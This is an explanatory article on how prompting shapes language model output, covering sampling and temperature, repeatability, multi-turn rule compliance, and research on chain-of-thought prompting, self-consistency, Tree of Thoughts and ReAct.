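# Chain-of-thought prompting, automated prompt search and the consistency of language model behaviour

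## What a prompt does, and what it would mean to guarantee behaviour

A prompt is all the text a language model receives before it produces its next output. It can be a one-line question or many pages of instructions, examples and documents. Prompting means choosing that text so that the model does a task well, and it requires no retraining or access to the model's internals. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as the main way people use large models. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Automated prompt search uses an algorithm to propose prompts, score them on examples and keep the best.

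Both techniques are mostly meant to raise the average score. A developer who puts a prompt in front of customers usually also wants the model to behave the same way tomorrow, or when a customer words the request differently, and to keep following its instructions at the twentieth message. How far prompting can provide this consistency depends on how a model turns a prompt into text.

### From prompt to text

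A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token and appends it to the text. This process repeats with the longer text until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

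*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support system that has received the words "refund order please" and can produce one of four next tokens, each of which stands for an action. The model's scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score, which gives 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, and divides each result by their sum, 19.125. Looking up the order gets a probability of 0.637 and denying the request gets 0.019.

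Temperature is a number T that divides the scores before this conversion, so that the probability of token i, with score zᵢ, is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

With the same four scores, Hydari and Iqbal obtain these probabilities:

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
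| Deny | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across tokens. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, discard unlikely tokens before sampling.

The prompt affects the output only through the scores. *Large Language Models* (2026) describes the prompt mathematically as the fixed start of a sequence, and the rest of the sequence as a draw from the probability distribution conditional on that start, so changing the prompt changes the distribution. A program would execute a line that forbids refusing refunds, whereas the same sentence in a prompt is one more input to the calculation of scores.

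Suppose that adding such a sentence lowers the score for denial from −1 to −3 and leaves the other scores alone. At temperature 1, the probability of a denial drops from about one reply in 52 to about one in 380, so a trial of fifty conversations would probably produce no denials. But softmax gives every token a positive probability, so no wording can reduce that probability to zero as long as the decoder draws from the full distribution. Top-k or top-p may remove the denial token in one context and leave it in another, because the cutoff depends on the scores. A single unlucky draw also has lasting effects, because the chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes all later tokens.

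### What the model receives

For each reply in a chatbot conversation, the application assembles one long sequence of tokens and sends it to the model. The sequence usually opens with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. The conversation so far comes next, and the application may add documents or the output of software tools. When the user writes again, the application sends the system prompt and the earlier messages and replies along with the new message. The model therefore receives the system prompt every time it replies, with more text around it each time.

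A prompt may also contain worked examples of the task, which is called few-shot prompting, as opposed to zero-shot prompting, which uses none. A developer who wants to sort complaints into categories might show the model five complaints with their correct labels and then a sixth without one. The examples do not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Zhao and colleagues list the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, called in-context learning, among the differences between OpenAI's GPT-3 and the smaller GPT-2, which could not do it well.

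All this text has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once. Barolo gives 400,000 tokens for GPT-5, a 2025 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for that newer model, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* gives one million for both models it covers. Barolo, citing studies from 2024 and 2025, notes that models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a prompt than to its middle, and that performance degrades when the window is completely full.

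### Kinds of model

The effect of a prompt also depends on the model's training. A base model has gone through only pretraining, which adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. It continues documents, and it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions because both are plausible continuations.

An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests paired with good responses, and often on human judgements of its answers, so that it treats a prompt as a request. A reasoning model has learned to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt does not ask it to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) names reinforcement learning as the basis of reasoning models. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to rewards for its outputs and needs no correct text for the model to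 copy.

Reasoning models have moved some controls out of the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning can be switched off on smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also tells developers to omit temperature for Fable 5.2, which always reasons. An effort setting outside the prompt controls how deeply the model reasons.

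Relying on wording to prevent reasoning can fail when the model changes. According to Anthropic's guide, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept the previous version, Fable 5.1, from reasoning first, but in the company's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. A request that tries to disable reasoning through the settings, however, always gets an error message, because ordinary code checks for it.

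### Four claims about a prompt

Someone who says that a prompt works may mean any of these:

- Average accuracy: over many test cases, the model gives the right output more often with this prompt than with another.
- Repeatability: the model gives the same result each time it receives the same prompt.
- Robustness to rewording: the result stays the same when someone rephrases or reformats the prompt without changing its meaning.
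- Persistence: the model keeps to a rule from the first turn of a conversation to the last.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to repeatability. Suppose two prompts each score 50% on a set of questions over many runs. With the first, the model answers the same half of the questions correctly on every run, while with the second it answers each question correctly on half of the runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases by taking the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The first prompt scores 1 and the second scores 0. A prompt that fails every time also scores 1, so the measure can't replace accuracy.

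One score for rewording is accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan" loses points. The ratio can miss changes, though. If paraphrasing makes a system fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed, the ratio is still 1 even though twenty results have changed.

Rabanser and colleagues applied twelve such measures to 15 models on two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. They tested agents, which are models that also take actions through software tools, and their overall score combines several properties, so the result does not isolate the effect of a prompt's wording. It is still some evidence against expecting the next model to be reliable just because it is more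 capable.

Some models no longer offer greedy decoding, and on those that do, it often fails in practice to make outputs repeatable. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature 0, to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. They got 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

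The cause was rounding. Computers round off as they add long series of numbers, so the order of addition slightly affects the total. On a typical server, that order depends on how many requests are being processed together, so other users' requests can change the answer to an identical prompt. When the engineers rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 completions matched, but the calculations were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

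Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) indicate that this numerical noise mostly matters for tokens of intermediate probability, whose ranking it can reverse. Reasoning models are especially exposed because, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, small rounding differences in their early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change how many answers are correct. Perfect repeatability would still guarantee only that a model gives the same answer to the exact same prompt, whether or not that answer is right.

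### From one reply to a whole conversation

A guarantee is a claim that holds for every case in a stated class, or with a stated probability under stated assumptions. Testing outputs one by one cannot show that a claim about open-ended text holds for every case, because there are too many possible outputs. Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token sequences with a vocabulary of 50,000. A probabilistic guarantee is more attainable, but it depends on its assumptions, which matter a great deal for persistence.

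Suppose a model follows a rule such as "never quote a price" in each reply with probability 0.95, independently of its other replies. The probability that it follows the rule for 20 turns is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A test that counts replies would show 95% compliance on average, yet nearly two in three 20-turn conversations would contain a violation. The probability of full compliance falls below one half at the fourteenth turn. To follow the rule through 20 turns with probability 0.95, the model would have to comply with probability 0.9974 at each turn, which allows about one failure in 390 replies. A new prompt that raised compliance per reply from 0.90 to 0.95 would be a clear success by average accuracy, but it would raise the probability of full compliance over 20 turns only from 0.12 to 0.36.

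The answer depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. If all the failures fall in one conversation out of twenty, because its subject provokes a violation at every turn, compliance per reply is still 0.95, but the rule survives in 95% of conversations. If every conversation contains exactly one violation, compliance per reply is also 0.95, but the rule survives in none of them. The same average over replies is compatible with any survival rate between zero and 95%, so a tester has to score whole conversations to find the actual rate.

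We can expect some clustering because a model's earlier replies are part of the prompt for its later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives evidence of self-conditioning, in which models make more errors when their own past errors are in the context. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved performance markedly, while asking the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. Removing older turns suited the task tested, in which no step depended on distant information, but many conversations do depend on it.

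Self-conditioning makes further failures more likely after the first one. For a given average failure rate per reply, more conversations therefore have no failures than independence would predict. Drift is a growing departure from an instruction as a conversation proceeds, so a compliance rate measured in the opening turns overestimates compliance in later ones. The exact survival probability over 20 turns is the product of 20 conditional probabilities, one for each turn, that the reply complies given that all earlier replies did. This formula doesn't assume independence, but estimating its later factors takes many long conversations.

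## Asking a model to reason in steps

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write intermediate steps before its answer, so each step becomes input for the ones that follow. A developer can ask for these steps by adding worked examples or a single sentence to the prompt.

### One problem, three prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a word problem, which asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt opens with a solved problem about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. When the prompt gave only the answer to Roger's problem, the model wrongly answered 27 for the apples. When the prompt also showed the working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9.

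Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the solved problem and added a sentence after the question instead.

| Prompt | Before the apple problem | After the apple problem |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, with an example | Tennis-ball problem; the answer is 11 | Nothing |
| Few-shot chain of thought | Tennis-ball problem; two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11; the answer is 11 | Nothing |
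| Zero-shot chain of thought | Nothing | "Let's think step by step." |

The zero-shot version calls the model twice because the prompt has no examples of how to present a final answer. The first call generates the reasoning. In the second, the software sends the question and that reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". It then takes the first number in the completion, so a reply of "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375.

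### From scratchpads to a single sentence

The idea of writing out intermediate results is slightly older than these prompts. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to fill in a "scratchpad" before answering. For 29 + 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then answers 86. The models had up to a billion parameters and were trained on sums with up to eight digits, then tested on sums with nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely on the longer sums, while models with one improved steadily with size.

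Nye and colleagues also tested scratchpads through prompting alone. Four worked examples raised a 137-billion-parameter model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1%. On short Python programs, accuracy rose from 11% to 26.5%, but only under relaxed scoring. The model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name, so strict scoring would have put its accuracy near zero. When the team trained a model on only 374 human-written programming tasks, using a scratchpad lowered its accuracy at predicting results from 10% to 5%.

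Wei and colleagues replaced these specialised formats with ordinary sentences and did no training. They wrote eight examples by hand and used the same eight for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. The hardest benchmark was GSM8K, a set of multi-step word problems. The table gives the percentage of these problems that OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM solved.

| Model | Parameters | Direct examples | Examples with reasoning |
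|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The previous best score, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 trained for the task and paired with a second model that checked its answers. These scores date from 2022, before reasoning models.

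Chain-of-thought prompting helped mostly on problems with several steps. It raised the largest PaLM's score on the multi-step benchmark MultiArith from 42.2% to 94.7%, but left its score on one-step problems unchanged at 94.1%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%.

Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues call the benefit "emergent" because nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from small models. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, cites a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that they may come from the choice of metric. Suppose a problem has five steps and the answer is right only if every step is. A model that gets each step right half the time solves 3% of such problems, and one that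 gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59%. Steady progress on single steps would then look like a jump in final answers. A model with low accuracy on each step might do better by guessing the answer outright, which would fit the losses in the table.

Kojima and colleagues tested the sentence "Let's think step by step" on a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. On MultiArith, the model solved 17.7% of the problems without the sentence and 78.7% with it. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. When the prompt instead contained eight examples, the model scored 33.8% and 15.6% if the examples left out the reasoning, and 93.0% and 48.7% if they included it. The sentence also raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, and adding a majority vote over many sampled chains, known as self-consistency, raised it to 70.1%.

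Some of the apparent gains came from a badly worded baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, adding "Let's think step by step" seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. When Kojima and colleagues instead extracted answers with the plain phrase "The answer is", the direct prompt scored 54.3% and the step-by-step prompt 52.3%.

The wording of the request mattered a great deal too. Here are some of the 16 phrases they tried on MultiArith:

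| Phrase | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| No phrase | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

Few-shot prompts had the same weakness on some tasks. Wei and colleagues asked LaMDA whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips. It was right 99.6% of the time with one co-author's examples, 71.4% with another's, and about 50% with direct examples. Two co-authors failed to write a working prompt for reversing a five-item list, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Both methods therefore raised average accuracy substantially but were not very robust to rewording.

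### Which part of the prompt does the work

A chain of thought is longer than a direct answer, sets up the arithmetic, and may bring relevant knowledge into the text. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these effects with ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method. They rewrote the examples so that the model would produce something other than full reasoning before its answer. The scores below are for LaMDA at 137 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection in which many problems take only one or two steps.

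| What the examples show | GSM8K (%) | MAWPS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Row of dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |

Writing only an equation helped on the easier set, where the model could read the equation off the question, but not on GSM8K. One GSM8K problem says that Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, applying the percentage to the minutes instead of the points. The expression happens to equal the correct total, 9, but LaMDA miscalculated it. With full reasoning, it first calculated the points for the second period as 4 × 1.25 = 5, then added the 4 from the first.

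Putting the reasoning after the answer in the examples removed the benefit. These examples contained the same facts and working, so if they helped only by activating relevant knowledge in the model, the order should have mattered little. But reasoning that the model writes after its answer cannot affect that answer.

The dots test whether extra tokens help by themselves, since each one gives the model another round of calculation. They didn't help in 2022, and *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, but cautions that larger models might differ. Some larger models now do benefit from filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had to answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when meaningless filler, such as a count from one upwards, came before the answer.

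According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B with a variable-counting task, but none helped with arithmetic. In one four-digit multiplication set-up where the model already scored 90.6%, Fibonacci numbers helped slightly, while lists of animals or fruits reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Filler never matched an ordinary chain of thought.

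*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models calculate at these positions. Its experiments copied the internal values that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had stored at the filler tokens of one problem into another problem, and the answers changed to match. The result of the dots ablation therefore holds for the models of its time. In newer models, extra computation explains some of the benefit of reasoning, though much less than the written content does.

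The reasoning in the examples need not be correct. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning in every example so that it no longer supported the answer. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The rewritten solution starts with the sister's 10 extra chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, subtracts an unexplained 6, and reaches 39, the correct number left.

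Wang and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-3 as Kojima and colleagues on 800 GSM8K problems. It scored 15.4% with examples that gave only the answer, 48.5% with examples that included valid reasoning and 39.5% with examples that included invalid reasoning. When it reached the right answer after invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always valid. Wang and colleagues report that the model kept over 80% of its performance with invalid examples. This is true of the score, but the model kept 73% of the gain over answer-only examples.

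They also doubt that valid and invalid examples differ systematically, but their own data are evidence against this. In 196 cases, exactly one of the two prompts succeeded. The prompt with valid examples succeeded in 134 of these and the one with invalid examples in 62, far from the even split we'd expect if validity made no difference. Correct reasoning in the examples did help this model, but most of the benefit came from something else.

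Much of the benefit of worked examples seems to come from their relevance and order. When Wang and colleagues kept Leah's numbers and the right answer but surrounded them with sentences about Patricia's hair, accuracy was 32.8%. When they instead shuffled the original sentences about chocolates, it was 25.8%. Both changes lowered accuracy more than invalid logic did. Replacing both the numbers and the topic lowered accuracy to 11.0%, below the direct prompt. These examples also ended in wrong answers, so irrelevance may not be the only cause.

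Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly learned to reason during pretraining, and that the examples showed it what kind of text to produce. Results from stronger models are consistent with this. None of the changes had a significant effect on Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained on chains of thought for such tasks. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reports that invalid examples barely changed the accuracy of ChatGPT or GPT-4, and that GPT-4 still solved 89.5% of the GSM8K problems with them.

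Examples may fail to teach a model an unusual method. The invalid examples consistently demonstrated bad reasoning, but the model still reasoned in the usual way. A company whose refund calculation departs from common practice might have the same problem, so it should check that the model follows the method shown and not just the layout.

### Why written steps add computing power

The ablations show that the model uses what it has written. Theory explains why this can matter even for a model that already has all the relevant knowledge.

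Nearly all large language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers. At each position in the text, a layer combines information from that position and earlier ones and passes the result to the next layer. Each layer processes the input positions in parallel, so a longer input adds more parallel work but doesn't allow a longer sequence of operations that each depend on the previous one. For any single token, the number of layers limits the length of that sequence. Once the model writes a token, however, the token enters at the bottom of the stack, and the calculation can continue through all the layers again. In an early version of this argument for scratchpads, Nye and colleagues argued that a model that must answer in one pass cannot use more computation on a harder problem.

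When five numbered cups in a row are shuffled many times, each shuffle acts on the arrangement left by the last one. A model that writes down the arrangement after every shuffle only has to apply the next shuffle to the latest arrangement. A model that must name the final arrangement at once has to combine all the shuffles within its fixed number of layers. It could merge the shuffles in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, but the number of rounds would still grow with the length of the list.

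In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any Boolean circuit of T gates if it writes T intermediate tokens, where T may grow as any polynomial in the input length. A Boolean circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that computes an output from ones and zeros.

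The proof assigns one token to each gate. For example, a circuit might have inputs x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, a first gate that computes NOT x₁, and a second that computes x₂ AND the first gate's output. The transformer writes 1 for the first gate. For the second, its attention mechanism, which fetches information from other positions, looks up x₂ and the 1 just written. The rest of the layer then computes 1 AND 1. The numbers that mark each token's position store the circuit's wiring. Each token requires only a lookup and one small operation, however many gates depend on one another in sequence.

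Li and colleagues use this to explain why the dots failed. A dot is the same whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Filler can still make room for more parallel work, which is consistent with the modest gains in newer models. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) covers designs that reuse results without producing text, by feeding a model's internal state back through its layers.

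How much the model writes also matters. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out what transformers can compute when the number of intermediate tokens grows at different rates with input length.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve |
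| Proportional to log n | At most problems solvable with an amount of memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can recognise, including the cup problem, and some harder problems |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

One example is deciding whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way streets. About n² intermediate tokens are enough for a model to solve this by following the streets systematically. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a model cannot solve it with no intermediate tokens, or with only about log n of them.

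Those conjectures remain unproved. The claim that a transformer cannot solve the cup problem without writing anything depends on the belief that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still describes the classes of problems that transformers can solve with chain of thought as "believed to be" more powerful than TC⁰. Li and colleagues proved one separation without a conjecture, by assuming that the transformer stores each number with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Such a transformer cannot tell whether a sufficiently long string of bits has an odd number of ones unless it writes intermediate tokens, and one token per bit is enough.

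### What the theorems leave open

All the positive results show that a transformer's parameters could in principle be set so that it solves the problem. They don't show that training will find those parameters, or that a prompt will make a trained model use them. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that only the limits carry over directly to trained models, because training can't teach a model to compute something that no setting of its parameters can compute.

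The constructions also differ from commercial models. Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard layer design. Li and colleagues allow a different set of parameters for each input length, while a real model uses the same set for all lengths.

The theorems also don't explain why steps help with the cafeteria problem. They concern problems that grow without bound, while this one takes two operations, which should fit easily into the dozens of layers of a large model. For short problems, a more plausible explanation is that people who write out solutions in the training text usually move in small steps, so the next step is easier to predict than the final answer. This agrees with the finding that examples mainly bring out skills from pretraining. Nye and colleagues suggest that writing down the intermediate result "3" also helps by replacing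 a slightly inexact internal state with a definite symbol, which may stop small errors from building up.

Li and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn to use the extra steps. They trained small models from scratch on several tasks, including tracking five objects as they were shuffled. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing. With hand-designed chains that gave the arrangement after each shuffle, even models with few layers did well. Because chains also provide more information to learn from, the researchers trained control models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without being able to use them as input. These models did much worse, which indicates that the benefit came from using the intermediate results as input. But the models given chains were trained on thousands of correct examples for one narrow task, while a prompt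 gives a general model eight examples or a sentence.

The constructions also work only if every token is right, and errors accumulate over steps as they do over the turns of a conversation. If each step is independently 99% accurate, only 37% of 100-step chains are free of error. Wei and colleagues warn that a model's chain is not guaranteed to follow a correct reasoning path. They read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had led to wrong answers on GSM8K. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost correct, with a calculation error, a misplaced symbol or one missing step. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence.

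## Choosing a more elaborate reasoning procedure

Because errors accumulate along a chain of thought, researchers have proposed many procedures that make the final answer depend less on one unchecked chain. They all require more computation than a single chain, and they suit different tasks.

| Procedure | What it does | Model calls | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | Samples several chains and takes the most common answer | One per chain | Answers that software can match and count |
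| Least-to-most prompting | Splits a problem and solves the parts in order | One to split, then one per part | A problem with clear parts |
| Tree of Thoughts | Searches over partial solutions | Several at each step | Partial solutions that the model can rate |
| ReAct | Alternates reasoning with tool use | One per step | A useful tool and closely matching examples |
| Self-Refine | Criticises a draft and rewrites it | One, then two per round | Faults that the model can spot |
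| Reflexion | Retries a task with notes on earlier failures | Several per attempt | A test of success and a task that can restart |

### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency keeps the chain-of-thought prompt, but software samples several chains and returns the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of finding the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 60 − 20 = 40 miles. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer of 25 miles, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

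Using 40 chains per question raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% and LaMDA's from 17.1% to 27.7%. Five or ten chains usually gave most of the gain.

A question with two possible answers shows what voting can and can't do. If each chain independently gives the right answer with probability p, the majority of five is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

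For p = 0.60, this is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 0.68. For p = 0.40, it is about 0.32. With 21 chains, the probabilities are about 0.83 and 0.17. Voting therefore makes the model's more common answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. For both values of p, the probability that two separate runs agree rises from 0.52 with one chain to 0.57 with five and 0.71 with 21. On a test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, voting would make the results more repeatable but leave average accuracy at 50%.

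Voting helps less when errors are correlated. Chains for the same question are sampled separately, but they share the model's systematic errors. If a model scores 60% because it always gets the same 60% of questions right and always fails the rest, voting changes nothing. Wang, Wei and colleagues found almost no gain when UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, answered yes-or-no questions about coin flips. It scored 50.4% with one chain and 50.5% with a vote over 40.

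Voting across several chains works better on questions with many possible answers, because the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong one. If a model reaches the right number in 40% of its chains and its mistakes are scattered over many different numbers, the right number will usually win. This probably explains much of the gain in arithmetic.

Voting also depends on variety among the chains. When LaMDA wrote only equations, which leave less room for variety, voting raised its GSM8K score from 5.0% to just 6.5%. Voting made up for a flawed prompt, however. Random numbers in the examples' reasoning lowered LaMDA's score from 17.1% to 14.9%, but voting over 40 chains raised it to 23.4%, even with the same flawed examples.

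Wang, Wei and colleagues found that agreement among chains correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, so a developer could send questions with narrow majorities to a person. A unanimous answer can still be wrong if the same error occurs in every chain.

### Splitting a problem or searching for a solution

Voting helps little when nearly every chain fails, as can happen on problems much longer than the worked examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the model first lists simpler subproblems, then solves them in order. Software adds each answer to the next prompt.

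One task was to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the model takes its earlier answer for "think, machine", which is "ke", and adds "g". The examples contained only two or three words. On lists of 12 words, a version of GPT-3 was right 74.0% of the time with this method and 31.8% with an ordinary chain of thought. In SCAN, a benchmark where the model turns commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, accuracy on the longer commands was 99.7% with this method and 16.2% with an ordinary chain of thought.

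These tasks are easy to split. On GSM8K, the method raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with at least five steps but fell from 76.7% to 74.5% on two-step problems. When a person wrote the split, the model could solve almost all the problems it had previously got wrong, so finding the split was the hard part. Zhou and colleagues also found that examples of splitting maths problems did not teach the model to split a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

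Some problems require trying several first steps, because it isn't clear which one leads to a solution. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the Game of 24, in which a player must make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a player can calculate 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

At each step, GPT-4 proposed possible equations and rated whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It rated each candidate three times, and software kept the best five. The results on 100 fairly hard games were:

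| Method | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4 |
| Vote over 100 chains | 9 |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate | 45 |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates | 74 |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation, which explains why keeping alternatives helped. Yao, Yu and colleagues treat the 49% as hypothetical because reaching it requires knowing which chain is correct. In this game, however, a short program can check every equation, so a developer could get 49% without a tree for $0.47 a game, compared with $0.74 for the 74% result.

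Tree of Thoughts depends on good proposals and ratings. The success rate was 64% when GPT-4 proposed and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated, but 31% with the roles reversed, so proposals mattered more here. In crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct but obsolete words such as "agend", which cut off the right branch of the search. On 100 GSM8K questions, a simple version of the method solved 90, compared with 86 for one chain, a small gain given that it can need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens.

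### Alternating reasoning with tool use

A model that lacks a fact may invent it in every chain and every branch. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, lets the model look up missing facts. The model writes a thought and then an action, such as a Wikipedia search. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested its method with PaLM. On FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain of thought 56.3%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, ReAct scored 27.4% and chain of thought 29.4%.

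Yao, Zhao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA answers to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same step, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. Combining the methods worked best. Falling back on a vote over chains of thought when ReAct ran out of steps raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%, though the vote alone scored 33.4%.

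Yao, Zhao and colleagues also tested ReAct on ALFWorld, a text game in which the model does household tasks such as finding a spray bottle and putting it on the toilet. The best ReAct prompt succeeded on 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. Each prompt contained two worked examples of the same type of task, and they tried six selections and orderings. ReAct's success rate ranged from 48% to 71% across these six, so the choice and order of examples mattered nearly as much as the thoughts.

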